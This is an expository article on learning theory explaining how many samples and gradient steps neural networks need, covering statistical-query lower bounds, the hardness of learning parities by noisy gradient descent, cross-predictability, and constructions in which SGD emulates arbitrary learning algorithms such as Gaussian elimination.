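# How many samples and gradient steps neural networks need: statistical-query, symmetry and cryptographic limits

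## Samples, steps and statistical queries

A neural network is a formula that turns an input into a prediction using many adjustable constants, called weights. Training usually relies on gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps to fit examples with known answers. The number of examples and steps needed depends heavily on the function that produces the answers. For some functions, a few dozen examples are enough to rule out every possibility but one, yet gradient descent on an ordinary network seems to need a number of examples or steps that grows as a high power of the input's length, or even exponentially. Researchers in computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computation learning requires, have proved some of these gaps. Others rest on an unproved assumption from cryptography or hold only for a simplified version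 of gradient descent. Distinguishing these cases requires exact definitions of the quantities involved and an abstraction from the 1990s called the statistical query.

### Training by gradient steps

A training example, or sample, is a pair (x, y): an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and a label y. Theorists usually assume that every sample comes independently from one fixed but unknown distribution. The simplest network of interest has two layers and computes

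f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + c₁) + … + a_M σ(w_M·x + c_M),

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function, for instance the one that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Each term is a neuron, and the number of neurons, M, is the width. A neuron has d weights in its list w, plus the constants a and c, so the network has P = M(d + 2) weights in all. With 100 inputs and a width of 1,000, that makes 102,000.

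Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures the error on each sample, and the theory mostly uses the squared loss, (f(x) − y)². The gradient of the loss is the list of its P partial derivatives, one per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. One training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over b samples).

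Here η is the step size, b the batch size, T the number of steps, and n the total number of distinct samples used in training. Success depends on the population loss, the average loss over the whole distribution, because a network with 102,000 weights can fit a few thousand samples perfectly and still predict badly on the rest.

### Three training regimes

In one-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step draws a batch of b new samples, so T steps use n = bT samples. For example, 10,000 steps with batches of 100 use a million samples. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) prove lower bounds for batches of one sample. They expect that larger batches could reduce the number of steps but would not change the number of samples.

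Full-batch gradient descent fixes n samples at the start and averages over all of them at every step. The number of steps T is then independent of n, so a thousand samples can serve for a million steps. For this reason, *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) treats full-batch descent separately from SGD on fresh batches. Much practical training lies between the two. It draws random batches from a fixed data set and goes over the set several times, so n is smaller than bT. When a sample is reused, the weights already depend on it, and its gradient is no longer an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population loss.

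Noisy gradient descent is an idealisation that makes proofs easier. Each step uses the exact gradient of the population loss, as if the batch were infinite, and then adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to every weight. The definition includes no sample count, but one can be estimated by matching the noise to sampling error. An average over b samples differs from the true gradient by about 1/√b in each coordinate (if the entries are of size 1 or so), and the step size η multiplies that error. So noise of size s corresponds to a batch of about (η/s)² fresh samples, and a run of T steps to n ≈ T(η/s)² samples. With η = 0.1 and s = 0.001, the equivalent batch is 10,000. *A Short Tutorial on the Computational Complexity of Deep Learning* (Misiakiewicz, 2025) offers this match between noise and batch size as a heuristic.

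Large enough gradients would make any fixed amount of noise negligible, so theorists clip the network's gradient to some maximum length R. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, count a noisy run as efficient if R, η and 1/s are all at most polynomial in d. SGD with batches and some added noise can carry out such a run, provided the prediction errors stay bounded. The noisy run still only loosely resembles ordinary SGD, where sampling noise depends on the data and the current weights, has different sizes in different directions, and changes during training.

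### What determines the target, and what it takes to find it

Suppose the label is the parity of five unknown bits out of 100, meaning whether the number of ones among those five bits is odd or even. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose the five bits. Twenty-six labels can form only 2²⁶, or about 67 million, different patterns, so telling all the candidates apart takes at least 27 samples. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so each random sample eliminates on average half of the wrong candidates. After 37 samples, the expected number of wrong candidates left is about 0.0005. The number of samples needed is therefore roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates, plus a small margin. Doubling the input to 200 bits adds about five samples.

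The number of candidate targets is an essential part of the problem. Misiakiewicz points out that if the target is known beforehand, an algorithm can output it without looking at any data, so no lower bound is possible. Hardness results for learning are therefore about families of targets.

A problem that needs few samples can still need a lot of computation. In the counting argument, the learner finds the target by checking every candidate, which is easy when there are 75 million. If the unknown set has 50 of the 100 bits, about 107 samples still suffice, but there are 10²⁹ candidates to check. Some families can be learned without this search, such as parities when every label is correct. For others, the known fast methods need many more samples than the minimum. Misiakiewicz gives the example of a target that depends on the input only through its projection on one hidden direction. A number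 of samples proportional to d is enough in principle, but for many such targets polynomial-time methods seem to require a higher power of d.

Ruling out every fast algorithm is hard, and proofs that do so generally rely on an unproven assumption, such as P ≠ NP or the security of an encryption scheme. Blum and Rivest showed in 1988 that deciding whether a three-neuron network can fit a given data set is NP-complete. Their result concerns worst-case data, however, and has little bearing on inputs drawn from a well-behaved distribution.

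The number of samples and steps that gradient training needs depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the step size, and it can need far more samples and computation than the best algorithm. To prove limits on gradient training, theorists look for a class of algorithms broad enough to contain gradient descent and narrow enough to analyse.

### Statistical queries

The class they use most often came from a different problem, learning from examples with some wrong labels. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, by Kearns, replaces the learner's access to individual examples with an imaginary intermediary called an oracle. The learner submits a yes-or-no property of a labelled example and an allowed error, and the oracle returns the probability that a random example has the property, to within that error. Kearns wanted learning to rely on the statistics of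 large samples rather than the quirks of particular ones. He required the allowed error to be at least one over a polynomial, and the property to be quick to check, so that averages over real samples could replace the oracle.

Kearns proved that any family of functions learnable from statistical queries is also learnable when a random fraction of the labels is wrong, for any fraction below one half. The restriction to statistical queries was mild, since nearly every family then known to be efficiently learnable could be learned this way, with the notable exception of parities.

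Current papers use a slightly more general version. A statistical query (SQ) is any function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1, and the oracle returns the mean of φ over the distribution to within a tolerance τ. The learner can choose each query based on earlier answers, but it must succeed for every sequence of valid answers. This makes lower bounds much easier to prove, because the person writing the proof can choose the answers.

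For example, suppose the label y copies one unknown bit of a 100-bit input, whose bits are drawn independently and uniformly from ±1. A statistical-query learner can query the mean of y·xᵢ for each bit xᵢ. The true mean is 1 for the copied bit and 0 for every other, so 100 queries with any tolerance below 1/2 identify it.

All these queries have the form "label times a function of the input". A learner restricted to that form is a correlational statistical query (CSQ) learner. When the label takes only two values and the distribution of inputs is known, the restriction costs nothing. With y = ±1, any query splits as

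φ(x, y) = ½[φ(x, 1) + φ(x, −1)] + ½ y[φ(x, 1) − φ(x, −1)].

When the label takes only two values, a statistical query splits into a part that does not involve the label and a correlational part. The learner can compute the mean of the first part unaided, so general queries are no more powerful than correlational ones. With three or more label values, general queries are strictly more powerful, because the learner can transform the label, for example by squaring it, before measuring correlations.

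### One gradient step as P queries

The connection with training takes one line of calculus. For the squared loss, the derivative of the population loss with respect to a single weight w is

2·E[f(x)·∂f/∂w] − 2·E[y·∂f/∂w],

where E is the mean over the distribution. The first term involves only inputs and the current network. The label enters only through the second term, which is the mean of the label times a function of the input. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states the result for a known input distribution and derivatives scaled to lie between −1 and 1: each coordinate of the gradient takes one CSQ. A step on a network with P weights therefore amounts to P queries, and a run of T steps to TP queries. For the network of 102,000 weights, 10,000 steps come to about a billion. Some other losses call for queries that are not correlational, but they are still statistical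 queries.

An oracle's answers contain errors, so an SQ learner can only follow the training run approximately. In noisy gradient descent, the added noise masks those errors. If the errors are small enough relative to the noise, a run with oracle answers has almost the same distribution as one with exact gradients, and their randomness can be arranged so that they coincide at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. Misiakiewicz's version of the argument requires a tolerance of δ(s/η)/√(TP). With s/η = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and a billion queries (TP = 10⁹), the tolerance is about three billionths, so the oracle must be very accurate. Directly comparing a noisy run on the true labels with one on uninformative labels gives sharper limits, which depend on the number of weights only through the gradient length R.

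For SGD with batches, Abbe and colleagues proved a corresponding result with rounding in place of noise. Suppose gradients are rounded to multiples of some precision ρ. If bρ² exceeds a constant times log(TP/δ), then TP statistical queries of tolerance ρ/8 achieve whatever SGD achieves, up to an extra error δ, because the sample average is so close to the true average that rounding hides the difference. The batches this requires are large. With ρ = δ = 0.01 and TP equal to a billion, b must exceed about 250,000 times that constant. With small batches and fine precision, the guarantee no longer holds, and SGD on a specially designed network can learn problems that statistical queries cannot.

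### Reading the tolerance as a number of samples

An SQ learner never handles samples, so "how many samples does it need?" has no direct answer. The usual substitute comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The average of n independent values between −1 and 1 differs from the true mean by more than τ with probability at most 2·exp(−nτ²/2). To answer q queries within τ, all at once and with failure probability δ, it is enough to have

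n = 2·ln(2q/δ)/τ².

For the 100 queries in the single-bit example, with τ = 1/3 and δ = 0.01, this gives 179 samples. That is far more than the minimum of seven from the counting argument, but still a small number. Tightening the tolerance to 0.01 raises the figure to about 198,000, while using 100 times as many queries at τ = 1/3 raises it only to 262. The sample count depends much more on the tolerance than on the number of queries, which is why researchers read τ as roughly 1/√n, or n as roughly 1/τ².

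Misiakiewicz applies the formula to any SQ algorithm, but strictly it covers only queries fixed in advance. In gradient descent, each query depends on earlier answers, and once a learner has adapted to a data set, averages over that set can be inaccurate estimates of the true expectations. Drawing fresh samples for each round restores the guarantee but multiplies the total number of samples by the number of rounds, which gives n = bT, as in one-pass SGD.

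Lower bounds in the SQ model come in two forms. The first is q/τ² ≥ B, where B depends on the problem. Evaluating one query takes about 1/τ² samples, so people interpret B as a lower bound on running time. The second is that no reasonable number of queries is enough unless τ is below 1/√B. Here people interpret B as the number of samples an efficient method needs.

This reading is a heuristic, because an algorithm that uses n samples need not behave like an SQ learner with tolerance 1/√n. Only the other direction is a theorem, which says that with enough samples, averages can replace the oracle's answers. Barzilai and Shamir call the link between SQ lower bounds and the samples or computation actually needed "merely a heuristic". The oracle's errors may be the worst possible for the learner, while sampling errors average out to zero and often have a structure that helps the learner. For some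 problems the SQ prediction is far too pessimistic even for plain SGD. Still, Misiakiewicz observes that SQ bounds often match the best known algorithms on noisy data, despite the harsh assumption about errors. He recommends treating them as signs of hardness rather than as barriers, which seems about right given how the two kinds of noise differ.

### Parities as a coordinate system

Many of the hard targets are parities, because any two different parities are uncorrelated when all 2^d inputs are equally likely. If each input bit is written as −1 for a one and +1 for a zero, the parity of a set S of bits is the product of the bits in S, which is −1 if the number of ones is odd and +1 if it is even. When the parities of two different sets S and S′ are multiplied, any bit in both sets cancels because its square is 1, leaving the product of the bits that belong to exactly one set. There is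 at least one such bit, and since the bits are independent and each averages zero, the product also averages zero. The two parities therefore agree on exactly half of the inputs.

There are 2^d parities (counting the empty one, which is always 1) and 2^d inputs, so every function on the inputs is a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way. This is the Boolean Fourier expansion. The weight of each parity is its correlation with the function. For two bits, the function that equals +1 when both bits are +1 and −1 otherwise is

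−½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂.

The squares of the four weights add up to 1, which is also the mean square of the function. This equality, Parseval's identity, holds for every function on the inputs. So a bounded function can correlate noticeably with only a few parities, which is why SQ algorithms cannot efficiently learn an unknown parity.

Networks usually start from random weights drawn independently from one distribution symmetric about zero, so no input bit or sign is special at the start. Training a fully connected network from such weights is equivariant, meaning that shuffling the input bits or flipping their signs throughout the data changes the trained network in the same way. A network that can learn one parity of five bits can therefore learn every parity of five bits equally well.

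## Parity of an unknown subset of bits

Here the hidden subset S can have any size. It is drawn uniformly at random from the 2^d subsets of the d input bits, and each label is the parity of the bits in S. The inputs are uniform over all 2^d bit strings, and the labels have no noise. The learner knows all of this except S, and it succeeds if it predicts new labels noticeably better than chance. With 50 bits there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ subsets, most of them containing around 25 bits. Gaussian elimination modulo 2 recovers a typical S exactly from about 60 samples, but gradient descent with a little noise on its weights provably needs about a billion steps or more, whatever network it trains.

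### Sixty equations in fifty unknowns

Write the input bits as 0 and 1, and let the label be 1 when the parity is odd. Let cᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to S and 0 otherwise. Each sample (z, y) then gives one linear equation in the unknowns,

c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … + c_d z_d = y (mod 2).

Take three bits and the samples 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0. The equations are c₁ + c₂ = 1, c₂ + c₃ = 1 and c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0. Adding the first to the third leaves c₃ = 1. The second then gives c₂ = 0, and the first gives c₁ = 1, so S contains the first and third bits. Gaussian elimination does this systematically, adding equations to one another until each contains a single unknown. It takes roughly d³ operations for d bits, or about 125,000 for 50 bits.

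By the same counting as for parities of five bits, the chance that any wrong candidate fits all n samples is below 2^(d−n). With d + 10 samples, this chance is below one in a thousand for any d. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) gives the requirement as d plus a multiple of log d, so that the chance of failure goes to zero as d grows.

Flipped labels ruin Gaussian elimination because adding equations also adds their errors. If each label is wrong independently with probability p, a sum of k equations has the correct right-hand side with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2p)^k. For 50 bits, elimination adds about 25 equations to isolate each unknown. With p = 0.1, each computed cᵢ is then correct with probability 0.502.

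One can instead run elimination on many random selections of 50 samples and hope that one selection contains no errors. Each selection has a 0.9⁵⁰ chance of this, about one in 194, so several hundred attempts will probably be enough. For 500 bits the chance is about one in 10²³. The best-known improvement, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, adds together samples whose inputs agree on long stretches of bits, which cancels many unknowns with relatively few additions. Misiakiewicz gives its running time as 2 to a power of order d/log d, which is far below 2^d but still impractical for large d. Cryptographers rely on the assumption that no fast method exists.

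Elimination needs the exact label of each sample, but a statistical-query learner gets only averages over many samples, which do not contain those labels in usable form.

### The statistical-query lower bound

Kearns proved, without assumptions about P versus NP or cryptography, that no efficient statistical-query algorithm learns parities. In 1994, Blum and colleagues, including Kearns, identified the quantity underlying this result, now called the SQ dimension. In the version Misiakiewicz uses, the SQ dimension of a family is the largest N for which the family contains N functions, each with mean square 1, whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/N in absolute value. Any two different parities have correlation zero, so the SQ dimension of the parities is 2^d, the size of the family.

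The lower bound follows from an oracle that answers zero to every query. Correlational queries are enough because the labels take only two values. If the target is the parity of S, the true answer to a query φ is the Fourier coefficient of φ on S. By Parseval's identity, the squares of these coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² subsets can have a coefficient larger than τ in magnitude. Zero is a valid answer for every other subset, so each query rules out at most 1/τ² subsets.

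With 50 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, a query rules out at most a million of the 10¹⁵ candidates, so ruling out half takes more than 500 million queries. Until then the learner must output the same predictor for more than half of all the subsets, and by Parseval again a single predictor cannot correlate noticeably with more than a few parities. Misiakiewicz states the general result for N candidates and tolerance τ, which is that a learner with mean squared error below 1 − 4/N must make at least Nτ²/2 − 1 queries. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1, so the bound applies even to learners that do only slightly better than that.

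The bound is close to the best possible at constant tolerance, because a learner can query the correlation with each of the 2^d parities. A learner limited to polynomially many queries needs a tolerance τ not far above 2^(−d/2), which is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for 50 bits. Under the usual reading of τ as 1/√n, that corresponds to about 10¹⁵ samples, whereas Gaussian elimination needs 60. Parity is the standard example where this conversion from tolerance to sample size fails. Label noise doesn't entirely fix the problem, since the algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman also beats the SQ bound on noisy parities.

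### Gradient descent on coin-flip labels

Boix-Adserà, in *Average-case statistical query algorithms*, counted noisy gradient descent as TP queries and applied the SQ bound to parities. The resulting limit is strictly weaker than one from a direct argument that Abbe and Sandon had devised. The direct argument compares two training runs with the same network, distribution of starting weights and amount of noise. One run gets labels computed from S. The other gets coin flips independent of the input, so it cannot learn S. If the final weights have almost the same distribution in both runs, the first run has not learned S either. The version below, which has a sharper dependence on T, comes from Abbe and Boix-Adserà, as Misiakiewicz presents it.

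Write G(x) for the list of derivatives of the network's output at input x, one per weight, clipped to a length of at most R. With squared loss, and with the factor of 2 absorbed into the learning rate η, each step moves the weights by

−η·(E[f(x)G(x)] − E[y·G(x)]) + Gaussian noise of standard deviation s per weight.

The second mean, the only one that involves the labels, is zero for coin-flip labels. For real labels it is

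v_S = E[χ_S(x)·G(x)],

where χ_S is the parity of S written as ±1. So v_S is everything that the population gradient at the current weights reveals about the target.

Each coordinate of v_S is the Fourier coefficient, on S, of the matching coordinate of G. By Parseval's identity, the squares of these coefficients, summed over all 2^d subsets, equal that coordinate's mean square. Summing over the coordinates then shows that the total of |v_S|² over all subsets is the mean squared length of G, which is at most R². The average of |v_S|² is therefore at most R²/2^d. Given R, this bound does not depend on the network's width, depth or current weights. For 50 bits and a typical subset, the target-dependent part of the gradient has length at most about R/33,000,000.

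The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how well one can tell two distributions apart, and so how easily this tiny push can be detected against the noise. For two Gaussians with standard deviation s in every coordinate and centres a distance D apart, it equals D²/(2s²). If the two runs start from the same weights, the distributions of their weights after one step have centres η|v_S| apart, so the divergence from one step, averaged over S, is at most η²R²/(2s²·2^d).

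Divergences add up along a sequence of steps. The divergence between the complete weight histories of the two runs is the sum, over steps, of the one-step divergences at the weights that the coin-flip run visits. Those weights do not depend on S, which is why averaging over S remains legitimate at every step, however cleverly the network adapts. After T steps the average total is at most

T·η²R²/(2s²·2^d).

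Pinsker's inequality turns this into a statement about probabilities: the chance of any event differs between the two runs by at most the square root of half the divergence. On average over S, that gap is at most (ηR/2s)·√(T/2^d). The coin-flip run itself has an average accuracy of at most ½ + ½·2^(−d/2), because its final predictor is a fixed function as far as S is concerned. Adding the two gives

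average accuracy ≤ ½ + ½·2^(−d/2) + (ηR/2s)·√(T/2^d).

To get well away from one half, T must be of order 2^d·s²/(η²R²).

Suppose there are 50 bits and s/(ηR) = 0.001, so that the noise on each weight is a thousandth of the longest update that clipping allows the label term to make. The bound then rules out perfect prediction before about 2⁵⁰ × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ steps. After a million steps, it limits average accuracy to 51.5 per cent. The table compares this with the other two methods.

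| Input bits | Samples for elimination (clean labels) | Queries to rule out half the subsets, τ = 0.001 | Noisy gradient steps, s/(ηR) = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | about 540 | about 1,100 |
| 50 | 60 | 5.6 × 10⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| 100 | 110 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

Less noise means fewer steps, but if the noise represents sampling error, each step then needs more samples. Under the rough match between noise and batch size, a run corresponds to T(η/s)² fresh samples, and the bound implies that this total is at least 2^d/R². With R = 1 and 50 bits, the run in the table uses a million samples per step and about 10¹⁵ in all.

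Even very small noise can make gradient descent fail. Abbe and Sandon prove that for all large enough d, noisy gradient descent on a network of polynomial size fails to reach an accuracy of ½ + 2^(−d/10) if it takes fewer than 2^(d/10) steps, with a learning rate and clipping range of at most 2^(d/10) and a noise variance of at least 2^(−d/10). If noise that small were added to the labels, rounding would remove it and Gaussian elimination would still work. It hurts gradient descent because averaging over all inputs has already cancelled nearly everything in the gradient that depends on S.

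They also argue that every condition is needed. A network of exponential size could have a separate part for each subset. With unlimited steps, the weights might reach a good configuration by chance. Without noise, parts of the network could start exactly at a maximum of the loss, where even the smallest perturbation grows over time.

### Cross-predictability

The comparison with coin flips works for other families of targets, and Abbe and Sandon gave a number that indicates when. They introduced it in an earlier paper, Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, and called it cross-predictability. Draw two targets F and F′ independently from the distribution over targets, compute their correlation over random inputs, square it, and average over the draws:

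CP = E_{F,F′} (E_x F(x)F′(x))².

If the target is always the same function, CP is 1. If the target is a uniformly random parity, two independently drawn parities have correlation 1 when they are the same and 0 otherwise, so CP = 2^(−d).

Their general theorem caps the accuracy of noisy gradient descent at ½ + (J/s)·CP^(1/4). J, the "junk flow", is the learning rate times the gradient's length, summed over all steps of the coin-flip run. With clipping, J is at most of order TηR. So if CP shrinks faster than one over every polynomial in d, no polynomial-size network learns the family by noisy gradient descent with polynomial resources.

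This bound, with its fourth root, is weaker than the parity bound for two reasons. First, for a general family, the argument only bounds the average squared label term in the gradient by R²·√CP. For parities the bound is R²·CP, because the parities are spread evenly over all directions in the space of functions. Second, the theorem adds up the gaps between the runs one step at a time, so its cap on the total gap grows like T, whereas adding divergences gives a cap that grows like √T. Even with the sharper exponent that Abbe and Sandon obtain for parities, adding gaps step by step only shows that training needs about 34,000 steps in the 50-bit example. Adding divergences squares that number and gives the billion steps.

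Cross-predictability and the SQ dimension usually agree on whether a family of functions is hard to learn. The SQ dimension is a worst-case quantity that depends on whether the family contains a large, nearly uncorrelated set, while cross-predictability depends on which targets are likely. Abbe and Sandon give an example where the two differ, a family made of the 2^d parities and about 2^(d²) functions that agree with the first input bit on all but d inputs. The parities make the SQ dimension at least 2^d. But a uniformly drawn target is almost certainly one of the other functions, so predicting the first bit is nearly always right.

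A family of functions can also have high cross-predictability (CP) and still be hard to learn. Boix-Adserà mixes the parities in equal numbers with functions that equal −1 everywhere except at a single input. Two functions of the second kind agree almost everywhere, and two draws are both of that kind a quarter of the time, so CP is about ¼. But half of the targets are still parities, which are as hard to learn as before. He repairs the measure by allowing a restriction to part of the family, with a penalty for how unlikely that part is. Low cross-predictability is therefore strong evidence that a family is hard for gradient descent, but high cross-predictability is only weak evidence that it is easy.

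### Early experiments

Parity was a standard embarrassment for neural networks long before these proofs. It was a central example in Minsky and Papert's book on perceptrons, the simplest networks, and that book contributed to the scepticism about neural networks in the 1970s. Perceptrons could not represent parity. Modern networks can, easily. For two bits written as ±1,

x₁x₂ = 1 − max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 2) + 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂),

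which uses two neurons, and Misiakiewicz shows that k neurons suffice for k bits. What remained was whether training would find such weights.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, tested this by training a network on uniformly random inputs labelled with the parity of one randomly chosen subset of their bits. The network had one hidden layer of 10d neurons, although 3d/2 would have been enough to represent any parity, and was trained with the hinge loss, a standard loss for two-class problems. Accuracy after a fixed number of iterations fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing in any reasonable time.

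Their explanation was the first half of the derivation above. For any family H of uncorrelated targets, they proved that the variance of the gradient over the choice of target is at most G²/|H|, where G bounds the typical size of the network's derivatives. For parities |H| is 2^d, so the gradient at any given point is nearly the same for all targets. At 30 bits its target-dependent part is around 1/33,000 of G, while a batch of 100 samples has a sampling error of around a tenth of G. If that error is treated as independent Gaussian noise, the step bound is about ten million. Failure at 30 bits is therefore roughly what one would expect, although the comparison is only heuristic.

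In a second experiment in the same paper, each input was a set of k pictures, 28 by 28 pixels, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the label was the parity of the k slopes. Training on that label alone was much slower than also training part of the network on the individual slopes, and for larger k it made no progress, even though it ran for 20,000 iterations and the other method for only 2,500. The slope labels removed the difficulty because each slope correlates with its own picture, while the parity correlates with no single picture.

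The 2018 paper by Abbe and Sandon also used images. They took a 13 × 13 grid, coloured each of the 169 squares black with probability one half, and labelled the image by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons on 1,000 such images, with a step size of 0.1, for up to 80 passes over the data. It fitted the training images but did no better than guessing on 1,000 new ones. Gaussian elimination would need only about 180 images to find the labelling rule, so the training set contained more than enough information to determine it.

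This result is for one architecture at one size, and the target was the parity of all 169 bits, not of a hidden subset. The paper predicts the same outcome for the parity of half the squares. Since the starting weights treat all squares alike, one particular half should plausibly behave like a random half. This argument doesn't extend the full-set result to hidden subsets, because the full set is the only subset of its size.

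### Sampling noise and single subsets

The proof for noisy gradient descent requires the added noise to be independent of the data, but the sampling noise in real SGD carries information. The gradient from one sample depends on that sample's exact input and label, which elimination needs and averaging destroys. Abbe and Sandon object to the gradient-variance argument on these grounds, noting that a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs, so an uninformative average gradient does not prove that SGD fails. They also prove that SGD on single samples learns parities when the network and its starting weights are specially built for the purpose.

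Their general theorem replaces CP with 1/m + CP for fresh batches of m samples. This barely changes the bound when m is enormous, but the bound weakens as m shrinks. The fourth root of 1/m + CP is already about 0.1 at m = 10,000, and it is at least 1 at m = 1, where the bound rules out nothing.

Abbe and Sandon also have two partial results for single-sample SGD on random parities. The first shows that SGD fails for up to 2^(d/24) steps if every weight has O(log d) bits of precision and each step changes only o(d/log d) weights. The second adds noise to the starting weights and to each update, for a network whose loss has bounded derivatives. As the learning rate η shrinks and the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/η, the accuracy falls to that of guessing, apart from an allowance for the chance that the derivatives exceed their bound. The noise needed on each step scales as η^(3/2),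 much less than the update itself. They only conjecture that SGD fails for an ordinary network with random starting weights and no added noise.

The bound is also an average over subsets, so it implies nothing about one subset named in advance. Anyone who knows S can start the network at weights that already compute its parity. Drawing the starting weights symmetrically across the input bits prevents this, because training then treats all subsets of the same size alike, and failure on average means failure on each. The same Parseval argument applies, with the number of subsets of that size in place of 2^d. For 25 bits out of 50 there are 1.3 × 10¹⁴ such subsets, and the noisy run above needs about 130 million steps. For all 50 bits there is only one subset, so the bound gives no limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already noted that a suitable recurrent network, which reads its input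 one bit at a time, can learn the parity of all the bits. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) is about learning a single fixed parity.

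## Networks built to run any learning algorithm

One-sample SGD can learn a random parity of 50 bits from about a hundred examples if the network and its starting weights are designed for the task, even by someone who doesn't know the hidden subset. This is a special case of a theorem by Abbe and Sandon. Suppose some polynomial-time algorithm can learn a family of yes-or-no functions from polynomially many samples. Then there is a network of polynomial size, with starting weights that a polynomial-time program can write down, on which one-sample SGD reaches the same accuracy, apart from a loss that vanishes as d grows. The network amounts to a small computer, with its program stored in weights that never change and its memory in weights that training flips from one value to another.

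### Fixed weights and flipping weights

The program relies on neurons with flat regions. Abbe and Sandon use an activation function that equals z³ for z between −1 and 1, and stays at 2 for z above 3/2 and at −2 for z below −3/2. If a neuron's total input always falls in one of the flat regions, small changes to its incoming weights don't affect its output, so the gradient for those weights is zero and SGD never changes them.

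Let 2 stand for true and −2 for false. A neuron that adds two such signals and subtracts 2 receives 2 if both are true, and −2 or −6 otherwise, so it computes AND while its input stays in the flat regions. Adding 2 instead gives OR, and a single weight of −1 gives NOT. The network can run any computation made of these gates throughout training, using one neuron per gate.

A memory bit is the sign of one weight at the start of a chain of neurons that leads to the network's output. The fixed circuit can block this chain by giving one neuron in it an input of exactly zero, where z³ has zero slope, so no gradient passes. If the chain is open and the network's output is wrong, the gradient reaches every weight in the chain. Abbe and Sandon choose the step size so that one step multiplies each of these weights by exactly −1, which flips the bit.

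Flips can happen only after a wrong output, because the squared loss has zero gradient at a correct one. A learner that updates only on its mistakes gets a biased selection of samples, and an arbitrary algorithm could behave unpredictably on it. The construction therefore appends two random bits to every input. During learning, the network uses one as a guess at the label and outputs the opposite, so the output is wrong exactly when the guess is right. This happens half the time whatever the sample is, so the samples that reach the memory are an unbiased selection, though learning needs about twice as many samples. The other bit supplies randomness for algorithms that need it.

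### Gaussian elimination by SGD

For parity, the memory holds a list of samples. When a new input x arrives, the fixed circuit checks whether x is a sum, modulo 2, of inputs already on the list. If it is, the sum of their labels modulo 2 is the correct label, and the network outputs it. Otherwise the circuit takes a random guess g, outputs the opposite of g, and opens the chains that would add (x, g) to the list. If the true label is g, the output is wrong and one SGD step writes the sample into memory. If not, the loss is zero and nothing changes.

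For 50-bit inputs, the list takes 2,550 bits of memory and a counter takes six more. Nearly every random input is independent of the earlier ones until the list is almost full, and each independent input has a 50% chance of entering it. Filling the list takes about 103 samples on average, compared with about 52 without the guessing. After that, every prediction is correct, the loss is zero and the weights stop changing.

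The published network needs at least 10⁷⁹ units. Its output is the sum of contributions from the open chains, and repeated cubing makes each contribution tiny. The sum has to be exactly 1 or −1 at every step, so dummy memory units supply the remaining contributions. The minimum does not grow with d, so the network's size is still polynomial in d. Abbe and Sandon remark that raising inputs to the power 11/9 instead of cubing them would reduce the minimum to around 1,000.

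The designer does not have to know which learning algorithm suits the problem. Given a limit of d^c on samples and on time per sample, for some constant c, one network can run every learning program of up to log log d bits in parallel and keep whichever does best on fresh samples. Any given program is included once d is large enough, but the d required is enormous. With a million input bits, the network can try only programs of at most four bits.

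Abbe and Sandon also built a version that tolerates some noise. It writes to each memory unit only once, and the network outputs ½ while it learns, so that either label produces a gradient. One step doubles the weights on an open chain if the label is 1 and multiplies them by −2 if the label is −1, so the sign records the label. If the algorithm needs t samples, this version tolerates an error of up to 1/(d²t) in every weight at every step. Far smaller noise stops gradient descent on the population loss from learning parities, because averaging leaves almost no trace in the gradient of the subset that defines the parity.

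This version uses a step size of about 2 × 10⁸³, and its proof assumes that d is above 10²³. Abbe and Sandon call their choices "in many ways unreasonable" and point out that running the algorithm directly is far more efficient. They sketch a less extreme design that might work, in which memory weights start at a local maximum of the loss and move away from it after a small perturbation, but they do not prove that it works.

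### Batch size and precision

Practical training uses batches and rounded arithmetic, and Abbe and colleagues worked out how much of the result still holds under those conditions. They clip every entry of each sample's gradient to the range from −1 to 1, average over the batch, and round every entry of the average to a multiple of ρ, the gradient precision. Each rounded entry can be off by up to 3ρ/4, and their theorems hold even for the worst errors within that limit. A precision of 1/1024 means ten binary digits after the point.

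If the batch size b is below 1/(8ρ), where ρ is the gradient precision, SGD can simulate any learner that works from samples, with arbitrarily small additional error δ. If the learner runs in polynomial time and ρ is also below 1/12, the model can be a neural network of polynomial size. For one-sample SGD, rounding gradients to multiples of 1/16 is precise enough. For larger batches, the rounding theorem limits SGD to the power of statistical queries once bρ² exceeds a constant times log(TP/δ). When T and P are polynomial in d, the threshold for b is of order log(d)/ρ².

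At any batch size b, SGD can carry out any SQ algorithm by repeating each query over several steps and averaging the answers. With a precision of τ/16, k queries of tolerance τ take on the order of k·log(k/δ)/(bτ²) steps, or k steps if the batches are large enough. SGD can never beat sample-based learning in general, because a run of T steps is itself an algorithm that uses bT samples.

With ρ = 1/1024, the lower threshold is 1024/8 = 128, so batches of up to 127 samples are small enough for the simulation. The upper threshold is about a million (1/ρ²) times log d, up to a constant factor. The constant in the proof is 128, so with TP equal to a billion and δ = 0.01, the theorem applies only to batches of more than about 3.6 billion samples.

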